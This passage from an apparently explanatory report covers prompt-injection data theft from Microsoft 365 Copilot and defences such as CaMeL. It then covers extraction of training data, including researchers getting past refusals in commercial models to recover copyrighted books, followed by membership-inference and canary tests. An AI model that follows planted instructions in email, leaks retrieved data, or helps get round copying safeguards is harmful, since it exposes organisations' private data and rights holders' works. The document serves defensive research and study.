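With 10 markers among 10,000 records, an attacker who takes 100 records at random has about a 10% chance of taking a marker. An attacker who takes a single email, as in the SearchLeak test, has a 0.1% chance. Attackers don't choose at random, though. The EchoLeak email told Copilot to look for the most sensitive information it had, so a tempting marker, such as a document that seems to list passwords, should be taken more often. But Copilot may also show the fake passwords to an honest employee, who sets off the alarm by trying one. The alarm may also never go off if the thief doesn't use the stolen data.

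An application could also track where each piece of text in the context came from, recording, for example, that one passage came from an outside sender and another from an internal salary file. It could then raise an alarm if the model reads both and tries to load something from an unfamiliar address. This would detect the scope violations Ravia describes without judging the wording of the text.

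However, legitimate requests often combine the same sources. An employee may ask Copilot to compare a supplier's emailed quote with the internal budget, which requires both. Tracking also fails when text loses its label. If an employee pastes a paragraph from an outside email into a company document, the software may then treat that paragraph as internal. Notes in an assistant's memory have the same problem unless the application saves their origin with them.

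Finally, software can scan the assistant's output before anyone sees it, looking for things like card numbers, passwords and web addresses that contain suspiciously long strings. Scanning works well for information with a recognizable format, but it can miss secrets written in ordinary prose, such as a plan to buy a competitor. It can also miss encoded data, a weakness Varonis describes in connection with CoSnitch.

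Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still generating it, so a scan that waits for the complete answer may finish after the browser has requested an image. Taler recommends checking the output as it is displayed. That check would still miss ReLeak's code attack, which could send data without putting it in an answer.

### Closing one path at a time

Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Copilot kept nearly all its features, and each repair stopped an attack that had been shown to work.

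But only weeks after Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, Cato's researchers could use a similar route through Bing. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between July 29 and August 20, and Microsoft closed the Bing route on November 15, at least 87 days later. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes several other flaws in both versions of Copilot, which Microsoft has since fixed. Microsoft's entry for another flaw, CVE-2026-26129, has the same title as the entry for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

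This record suggests that Microsoft has been closing the channels that let data out without fixing the reason Copilot follows a stranger's instructions. It doesn't prove that Copilot is less safe than it was in 2025, because the number of flaws researchers find depends partly on how hard they look, and many of them study Copilot because many companies use it.

Reddy and Gujral recommend a stricter separation between outside text and internal documents. Labels around outside text may reduce attacks but don't create a firm boundary. Keeping outside email away from Copilot altogether is more reliable, and they report that Microsoft introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of it. However, Copilot then can't use customers' emails to help employees answer them.

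### Designs that track information

A more ambitious approach lets the model read outside text but uses ordinary software to control where information can go. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, CaMeL.

CaMeL uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from emails and documents but can't use tools. Separate software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before any action with outside effects, it checks this information against rules the developer wrote.

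The rule for combining information is simple. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, and the software produces v from x and y, then

R(v) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

For example, suppose Ana and Ben can read a salary file, and Ben and Carla can read a memo. Only Ben can read a summary of both. If the assistant follows a planted instruction to send that summary to an attacker's server, the software blocks it because the attacker isn't allowed to read the summary. The software doesn't need to recognize the instruction as an attack, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the wording is.

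This design would probably have stopped the EchoLeak theft in two places. The model that chose the actions would never have read the attacker's email, so the email could not have added a step. An image address that contained private data would also have carried the restrictions on that data, so the software could have refused to load the image.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks involving simulated email, banking, travel and workplace messages. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It also typically used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

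Some tasks are harder for CaMeL because it has to plan before it reads. If a user asks an agent to "do whatever my manager's email says", the planner can't choose the tools because it has no access to the email. Requests like this are also the kind that make prompt injection dangerous. The difference between 77% and 84% may be larger or smaller in a real office, depending on how often people make them.

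Someone also has to write CaMeL's rules. Strict rules will block harmless work or require repeated approval from the user, and loose ones will let private data out. CaMeL does not stop an outside email from making a summary false, because the summary stays with the person who asked for it and breaks no rule about who may read it.

More importantly, software can only check the channels its developer knows about. A developer who used such a design for Copilot might have restricted sending messages and loading images, but treated saving a Word file to the employee's own folder as safe. ReLeak's document attack would then have succeeded, because the data leaked when Microsoft's background software opened that file minutes later. To prevent this, the design would have had to track the data into the file and cover the program that opened it.

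Developers can remove an outward channel that users hardly need, which is a middle option between a full redesign and another narrow repair. For example, an assistant could refuse to load any image from an address that the model wrote. Users would lose some pictures in their answers, but that seems a minor loss in a tool for searching company documents. This rule would have closed three of the six attack paths in the table. The other three used web pages, saved files and code execution, which are much harder for an office assistant to give up.

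## Training text recovered from models: from GPT-2 to whole books

The Copilot attacks stole documents that the assistant had just retrieved. A model that retrieves nothing can still leak text from its training data.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorized a training example if its parameters hold information about that specific example, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces the example in its output. A model has to memorize a text before anyone can extract it, but some memorized text may never appear in the model's output.

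### Why models memorize

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters until it gives a high probability to each next token in the training text. For a text of n tokens, they reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all n tokens and p is the probability the model gives to token xₜ after the tokens before it.

A model can predict much of this text from general patterns of English. For example, the word after "thank you very" is usually "much". But those patterns don't predict the digits in "Dana's phone number is 555-0142", so the model can give them a high probability only if its parameters hold information about that number.

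Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) that models reproduced more training text when the text was repeated more often in the training data, when the model was larger, and when the tester supplied a longer opening. Each copy of a passage pushes the parameters towards the same words again, and larger models have more parameters in which to store details. A longer opening brings out more of what a model has already stored because it identifies the text more precisely. "It was a" could begin thousands of texts, while the first 50 tokens of a novel usually belong to only one.

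### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

In the standard test, researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data and give the model the first 50 (about 38 words). They count the passage as extracted if the model outputs the other 50 exactly.

A match of that length is unlikely to be a lucky guess. If a model had an even chance of getting each token right, it would get 50 in a row less than once in a quadrillion attempts. Some text is much more predictable than that, such as a standard software licence, so careful researchers also compare the results with those for text the model can't have seen. Cooper adds that the prompt must not supply the answer. A chatbot given the first line of a Harry Potter book and told to repeat it will do so whether or not it has memorized the line.

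In the first well-known extraction from a large language model, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out passages that looked memorized and checked them against the training data (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2021). Without needing to know how any passage began, they found hundreds of exact copies, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. The personal details had appeared in only one training document, so a model can memorize text that isn't widespread on the web.

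Chatbots are harder to test because they are later trained to answer a user rather than continue the user's text. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got round this training and extracted text from ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they accepted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched passages in a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, or about two printed pages.

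By 2025, researchers could recover nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with a short piece of the book's opening. Because the model is open, they could control how it chose each token. Users of commercial models have much less control, and the developers have usually added safeguards against copying.

### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, and 11 of the 13 were still in copyright in the United States.

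The researchers gave each model a short passage from the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer roughly matched the real text, they kept asking for more without supplying anything else from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 before those models would continue the text.

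They then compared the output with the book. Requiring an exact match would have been too strict for a text of this length, since one missing comma would spoil it. Instead, their software found identical passages, joined those separated by only a few words and discarded any that were still too short. A passage counted only if it contained at least 100 matching words. The score, near-verbatim recall, is

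nv-recall = m / |B|,

where m is the number of matching words in the passages that remain and |B| is the number of words in the book.

Suppose a model reproduces 60 words verbatim, gets two words wrong and then reproduces 70 more verbatim. The software joins the two pieces and counts 130 words, excluding the two errors. If the model had stopped after the first 60 words, the score would have been zero. Passages also have to be in the right order to count, so the method probably misses some memorized text.

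These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a book of about 77,000 words:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

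Claude also reproduced over 94% of *1984*, which is in copyright in the United States, and of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are not. But most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. None of the models got past the first stage with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel. They also failed with a novel published on July 31, 2025, after their training data ended, which the researchers included as a check. If a model had "recovered" that novel, something would have been wrong with the method.

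A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, is about 3,700. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* scored 97.5% but wasn't a clean copy, because it repeated long stretches of the novel.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the models, because they adjusted the settings separately for each model to get as much text as possible and mostly reported the best run. They also tested only a small number of books, which they chose because another model had memorized them, so the results can't show how much of a typical book these models would reproduce.

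The figures are better understood as minimums for the books tested. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again from the first sentence of each later chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more of the text it had memorized.

The results matter more as evidence of what the models contain than as a way to get a novel without paying for it. Extracting the copy from Claude cost far more than buying the book, and Gemini's copy was cheap but lacked almost a quarter of the text.

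Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their findings on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before making them public. All but xAI acknowledged the message. By November 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, although the researchers don't claim their work was the reason. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

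All four companies have since released new models, and no published study seems to have tested whether whole books can be extracted from them. The 2025 results are therefore weak evidence of how well current safeguards work.

### Text that comes out only sometimes

A chatbot usually chooses each token partly at random, so a test with a single attempt can easily miss a memorized passage that another attempt might reproduce. Probabilistic extraction instead calculates the chance that the model will produce the passage.

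The probability p of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If p is 1% for a 50-token passage, the model gives each correct token a probability of about 91% on average, since 0.91⁵⁰ is roughly 0.01. Researchers who can see the model's probabilities can calculate p without generating any text.

As with prompt injection, the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If p is 1%, the chance of getting the passage at least once in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, reaches 99% at n = 459. A developer who tried the prompt once would probably not see the passage and might conclude that it was safe, while an attacker who used a program to send that many requests would almost certainly get it. At p = 0.1%, the attacker would need about 4,600 requests, which is still practical for a program.

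Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Llama 1 13B, an older open model, produces one passage exactly with a probability of 14.3%, or about one attempt in seven. The standard test misses this passage because it checks only the output the model produces when it always takes the most probable token, and that output differs slightly from the book.

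That slightly different output would probably concern a copyright owner just as much. The exact passage and two close variants have a combined probability of at least 35.8%, more than twice that of the exact passage alone. But checking every variant is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has over a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two places. Estimating the total from random samples is slow and can take about 100,000 attempts for a single passage.

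Cooper and colleagues therefore keep only the most probable partial continuations at each step, typically 20. At the end, they add up the probabilities of those that closely match the original. The total is a guaranteed minimum, because the search can miss variants but can't count one that doesn't exist. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

They tested this on Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2 32B, an open model. For 1.42% of the passages, the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing an exact copy. The share rose to 2.57% when close copies also counted, so checking only for exact copies would have missed almost half of these passages. Some passages had no chance of being reproduced exactly but more than an 85% chance of being reproduced nearly word for word. Outsiders can't run this test on most commercial models because it requires access to the model's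 probabilities.

### Personal data as a target

Personal data such as a phone number is only a few tokens long, so it can't meet the 50-token standard by itself. A phone number also has to be exactly right, because a number with one wrong digit usually belongs to somebody else, while a novel with a few wrong words is still readable. Attackers can compare an extracted chapter with a published copy, but they may have no way to check a phone number except by calling it.

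Popular books are also easier targets because the web contains many copies and quotations of them. Most people's private details appear rarely, so a model is less likely to memorize any one of them. But a single leak can do serious harm, and that harm can be harder to undo than the harm to an author whose book is partly reproduced but can still be sold. For example, if a chatbot reveals the address of someone in hiding, they can't make it secret again.

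Unlike the models described so far, diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, found that these models leaked much less personal data than ordinary language models when given only the opening of a passage.

Wang and Asokan (2026) confirmed this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, but they argue that the test underestimates the risk because an attacker can also give a diffusion model the text that comes after a blank. They fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and an ordinary model of similar size, Llama 2 7B, on 10,000 emails from the Enron Corporation. They then measured how many of the email addresses in their test passages each model could recover.

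| Model | Given the text before the address | Given the text on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 16.3% | 40.5% |
| Dream-7B | 2.9% | 10.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.9% | 49.9% |

Llama 2 can't fill in a blank directly, so for the last figure the researchers had it generate 16 continuations and chose the one that best fitted the text after the address. LLaDA could fill in only 1.4% of the addresses before it was trained on the emails, so the trained model was not simply guessing them from people's names.

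This matters for organizations that publish redacted documents. Suppose a hospital trains a diffusion model on its letters, and a court later orders the hospital to release the letters without patients' phone numbers. Anyone with access to the model could ask it to fill in the missing numbers. In the Enron test, LLaDA recovered 28.9% of phone numbers this way and Dream recovered 35.8%.

Those rates are probably much higher than they would be for text that appeared once in a huge training collection, because the researchers trained on the emails five times to make sure the models memorized some of them. They could not test the original training data of LLaDA or Dream, which is not public.

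### Extraction as evidence in court

Copyright owners can use extraction to show that a company copied their work. According to Ahmed and colleagues, judges in two American cases in 2025, against Anthropic and Meta, found that training a language model can, within limits, be fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could output substantial copies of their books.

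A German case turned out differently. GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were, and received altered but recognizable lyrics. ChatGPT did not search the web for these answers, and the lyrics had been in its training data.

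The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA on November 11, 2025, in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*. It held that the memorized lyrics inside the models were copies under German law, even though no separate file in a model contains them, and that the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers also infringed copyright. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

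German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this exception could cover preparing a training dataset, but not the model's memorization during training. It also held OpenAI responsible for the model's answers. Responsibility might pass to a user who provokes a model into copying, but GEMA's questions were too simple for that. By the same reasoning, it could matter in a case about books whether the person who extracted the text had to defeat a safeguard.

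The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its related revenue and pay damages. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, which could rule differently or refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

On July 31, 2026, the same regional court ruled similarly on music, finding against the song generator Suno in another case brought by GEMA. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which stores a song in a compressed and slightly inaccurate form but is still a copy. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

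Litigants have an incentive to cite the highest numbers they can find. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training made three large models reproduce as much as 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper writes that current and prospective plaintiffs have asked about citing this result, but argues that it is not valid evidence.

Cooper mainly objects that the study counted any match of five or more words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could easily match by chance. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could sometimes reassemble the original wording from them. The study did not run the same test on books the models had never seen, which would have shown how many matches arise without memorization.

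In another control, the researchers further trained the models on invented stories instead of real books. GPT-4o still scored 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the study describes as near zero. As Cooper points out, the same figure can't be negligible there and evidence of memorization elsewhere. This objection makes the 85–90% figure unreliable, but it doesn't show that the models had memorized little, and Cooper accepts that the study's longest passages, of up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction.

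Cooper co-wrote both the study of commercial models and the work on near-verbatim estimates, and so is not a neutral outsider. But anyone can check the objections against the study's published method. The objections also don't depend on a view about copyright, and Cooper declines to take a side on whether training is fair use.

### What developers can do

Developers can start trying to prevent memorization before training by licensing protected works or leaving them out, removing personal details and deleting duplicate documents. Deleting duplicates should help because repetition encourages memorization, but finding them all is difficult. Software can easily find two identical copies of a novel, but may miss the same paragraphs scattered across reviews, fan sites and student essays. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change the result of training,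 offers a stronger guarantee for individual records.

Developers can also train a finished model to refuse requests for protected text. That makes casual copying less likely, but GPT-4.1 still had memorized text in its parameters even though it refused such requests, and Gemini and Grok did not refuse the first request. Further training for other purposes doesn't reliably erase memorized text either. When Wang and Asokan trained LLaDA to follow instructions after it had learned the Enron emails, it recovered fewer email addresses but roughly as many phone numbers.

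A developer could compare each answer with a database of copyrighted books and block long matches, but it is hard to decide how close a match has to be. A filter for exact copies would miss the near-verbatim passages that Cooper and colleagues measured, while a much looser one might block a student's legitimate quotation. Some of the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested had filters of this kind, but the filters did not prevent the long extractions.

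Filtering works less well for personal data. A developer can list famous novels to filter out, but a list of everyone's private phone numbers would itself be dangerous to keep. Software can recognize the format of a phone number, but the format doesn't show whether it is a restaurant's public number or a private individual's.

If a court orders a developer to remove a work from a finished model, the developer has no separate file to delete. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognized this difficulty but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements. The law firm suggests that companies may need to combine output rules, filters, licences and retraining. Retraining without the disputed text is the most thorough option, but it is expensive for a large model and would have to be repeated whenever another owner won a similar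 case. A licence avoids that problem for song lyrics because GEMA can grant permission on behalf of many songwriters, but no comparable organization can grant permission to use the private details of everyone named in a training dataset.

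## Testing a trained model for leaks: membership tests, canaries and matched comparisons

Extraction attempts can miss text that a model has memorized, so researchers have also developed tests that look for subtler signs of the training data, usually in the probabilities the model gives to particular words.

### Judging whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The answer can itself be private. If a clinic trains a model only on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has HIV.

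The simplest test uses the model's loss on the record, which is low when the model gives the correct output a high probability. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a record with a low loss is more likely to be a member of that data. But a polite email full of stock phrases is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it, while an unusual list of drugs may remain hard to predict after the model has trained on it.

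In 2017, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced a more elaborate test in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The tester trains several "shadow models" that imitate the model under test, and so knows which records were in each one's training data. The tester then uses the shadow models' outputs to train another model to distinguish training records from new ones, and applies it to the outputs of the model under test.

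The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, uses shadow models to judge each record separately. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe the steps for testing a record x:

1. Train many models on random samples of similar data, half of them with x and half without it.
2. Measure each model's score on x, such as its loss.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained with x, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
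4. Measure the score s of the model under test, and compare how likely that score is under each curve.

The result is the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = p_in(s) / p_out(s),

where p_in is the curve for models trained with x and p_out is the curve for models trained without it. Suppose the average loss on a certain email is 2.0 for models trained with it and 3.0 for models trained without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model under test has a loss of 1.8, the ratio is about 16, so that loss is 16 times as likely if the email was in the training data.

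Another email might be so formulaic that the averages are 1.0 and 1.1. If the model under test has a loss of 1.0 on it, the ratio is only about 1.02, and LiRA gives no reason to think the email was a member. The simple test would have flagged this email before the first one because its loss is lower.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Testers used to report how often a membership test was right on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show why this average can mislead. The first identifies membership with certainty for 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first completely exposes some people's membership, while the second is practically useless.

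They recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members a test finds) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). They compared several tests this way on a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories.

| Test | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% |
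| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

LiRA and the older shadow-model test have similar accuracies, but LiRA found 28 times as many members. Given 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, LiRA would correctly identify 840 members and the older test 30, and each would wrongly flag 10 non-members.

The simple loss test was good only at ruling records out. None of the 1% of photographs with the highest loss were in the training set. The test treats photographs with the lowest loss as the most likely members, but only 48% of the lowest 1% were in the training set.

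False accusations would still outnumber correct ones if members were rare enough, as with alarms for rare leaks in a running system. LiRA's advantage was also much smaller on text. On a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia, it found 1.4% of members at the same false-positive rate, while two earlier tests found 1.0% and 1.1%.

### Large models that see each text once

LiRA takes a lot of compute because each shadow model must be trained, so for years language model researchers either used weaker tests or worked with very small models and datasets. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models to find out whether earlier results were weak because of the tests or the models. Their models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and the reference models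 (another name for shadow models) were trained on over 20 billion tokens of web text.

Hayes and colleagues mainly report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC is an average, so it has the weakness that Carlini and colleagues described, but it is convenient for comparing many models.

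When the models trained on each text once, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the AUC ranged from 0.547, for a model with 489 million parameters, to 0.699, for one with 85 million. The largest model scored 0.553. LiRA therefore works on such models, but not very well. Because the AUC didn't rise or fall steadily with model size, it is risky to extrapolate to current commercial models, which are far larger.

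Membership was easier to detect when a model had trained on the same data repeatedly. The membership test had an AUC of 0.620 on a 44-million-parameter model after one pass through its training data. When the researchers trained the same design with two passes over half the data, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

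LiRA's verdicts on individual records were unreliable. Of the 1,000 records it most strongly identified as members of one model's training data, 713 were members. Guessing would have found about 500, so the test did better than chance, but its verdict does not prove that a company used a particular person's data. For many records, the verdict could change if the developer retrained the model with the data in a different order.

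Hayes and colleagues had no meaningful chance of extracting any of the 713 training-set members. The easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A membership test can therefore detect that a record was in the training data even when the model is unlikely to reproduce it, which makes the test a poor substitute for an extraction test.

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for large models, but their non-members were texts written after the training cutoff. Those texts contain new names and topics, so a test can tell members from non-members by age without detecting any memorization.

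### Fine-tuned models

A company that adapts a general model to its own documents may have only a few thousand of them and usually trains on each one several times. Membership is much easier to test in these models, and two studies from January 2026 found that earlier tests had underestimated how much they leak.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, because any good model predicts the easy ones. For each of these tokens, they check whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token. The score is P/N, where P is the sum of the increases and N the sum of the decreases. A document with increases totaling 12 and decreases totaling 4 scores 3. The tester needs the fine-tuned model and the original, but no shadow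 models.

The test was run on a small GPT-2 model after three rounds of training on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 66.3% of the members, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. At a rate of 0.1%, it found 14.0%, compared with 1.8%.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, slide short windows along a document and count how many suggest that it was in the training data. Fine-tuning greatly improves a model's predictions of technical terms that appear throughout a company's documents, even in documents it was not trained on, so these terms can dominate an average taken over the whole text. Counting windows limits their influence. Across 11 datasets, it raised the share of training documents found at a 1% false-positive rate from 5.2% to 14.6%.

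Both tests need the probabilities of individual tokens, which some commercial services supply but an ordinary chat window doesn't.

The fine-tuning method also affects the risk. LoRA, a popular method, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles, their test found 82.6% of members after ordinary fine-tuning and only 1.5% after LoRA. For the larger Llama 2 7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%.

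A different test found much more leakage after LoRA training than Ilić and colleagues did. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used one shadow model to test Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After LoRA training, the AUC was 1.00 on five datasets and 0.86 on the sixth. The two studies used different models and data, so their results don't contradict each other. But a company that relied on LoRA to protect its data because one test found little leakage could be badly mistaken.

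A developer can get an early warning without running an attack, by comparing the model's loss on new data with its loss on the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the ratio of the first to the second is strongly related to LiRA's success. If the loss is 2.0 on new documents and 0.5 on the training documents, the ratio is 4, which suggests that the model has learned a lot about the training documents specifically.

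### Planting canaries

A developer who still controls the training data can plant a made-up secret, or canary, and check whether the trained model has memorized it. Because the developer chooses the secret at random, the model can't have learned it from anywhere else. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard way to measure this memorization.

They start with a fixed sentence that contains a blank, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. They fill the blank at random, add the sentence to the training data and train the model as usual. Then they rank every possible number by the probability the model gives it. The canary's exposure is

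exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank),

where |R| is the number of possible secrets. Nine digits give a billion possibilities, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9. If the canary ranks first, its exposure is 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 bits, the highest possible value. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits.

The second result is still a serious leak. An attacker who tried numbers in the model's ranked order would reach the secret on the thousandth attempt, whereas someone without the model would need about 500 million attempts on average.

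A high exposure is unlikely to occur by chance. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, every rank is equally likely, so the probability of an exposure of at least k bits is 2⁻ᵏ. That is about one in 1,000 for 10 bits and one in a million for 19.9 bits.

Exposure can reveal a leak that ordinary use would miss. In one experiment, the canary was 281265017, and the trained model ranked it first out of a billion candidates. It was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the model's most probable first digit was 0, so always choosing the most probable next digit would not have produced the canary. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same measure on fine-tuned models to detect slight memorization that doesn't appear in their answers.

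The largest test in *The Secret Sharer* was of Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails. Google had trained it on the emails of millions of users, so it could have suggested one person's private words to another. The researchers inserted canaries into training data of about a billion word sequences, each between 1 and 10,000 times. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. The one inserted 10,000 times reached about 10 bits, which was still too low for the researchers' extraction method to recover it.

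That reassuring result depended on the huge amount of other training text. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, four copies of a canary were enough for the model to memorize it completely.

Canaries also help a developer choose between ways of training. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different settings, and one memorized the canary far more strongly than the other. Accuracy alone would not have shown a developer which model was safer. Stopping training early did not prevent memorization, because it began long before the models reached their best performance.

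Ranking a billion candidates to calculate exposure takes a lot of computation, so testers often compare the canary with a random sample instead. With 256 alternatives, the number Marek and colleagues used, a simple count can't distinguish an exposure of 8 bits from one of 30. Carlini and colleagues get round this by fitting a curve to the sample and estimating how many untested candidates would rank above the canary.

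Exposures also aren't comparable between secrets of different lengths. A four-digit PIN can't have an exposure above 13.3 bits, even if the model outputs it every time. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) extends the measure from language models to models that predict where people will go. The set of possible secrets has to suit each new use.

A canary is good evidence only about data that resembles it. Random digits are a reasonable stand-in for account numbers but a poor one for a patient's life story. A canary must also be in the data before the model is trained, so this method is of little use to an author or a patient who wants to test a model that a company has already released.

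### Comparing with text the model has never seen

Some extraction studies check their method on text the model can't have seen, such as a book published after the model's training cutoff. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that every claim of memorization needs such a comparison, and they use it to set a false-positive rate.

Cooper and colleagues show why a test for memorization needs a comparison with text the model can't have seen in training. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, it succeeds on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but they found that it also succeeds on a similar remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from 2026, long after the model's training data ended. Success with this method therefore doesn't show that the model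 memorized Gretzky's line, though the model may well have done so.

Their own test starts with a passage that might be memorized, the candidate, and N control passages from outside the training data. The controls should match the candidate in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable they are. The tester gives every passage a score, such as the probability that the model will continue its opening correctly, and then calculates

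p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1).

Suppose four of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate. Then p = (1 + 4) / (1 + 999), or 0.5%. If the tester decided beforehand to accept a false-positive rate of 1%, this result supports a claim of memorization. With only 50 controls, p could not fall below 1/51, or about 2%, so no candidate could meet the 1% standard.

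The chosen false-positive rate applies to each passage separately. At a rate of 1%, a tester who checks 5,000 passages that the model has not memorized should expect about 50 false claims of memorization.

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in that data, and their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, which were too recent to be included. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 10 exactly.

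It did so for 7.54% of the candidates, but the test's false-positive rate, measured on the controls, was 1.84%. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54, or about 24%) were therefore false positives, though the comparison doesn't identify which ones.

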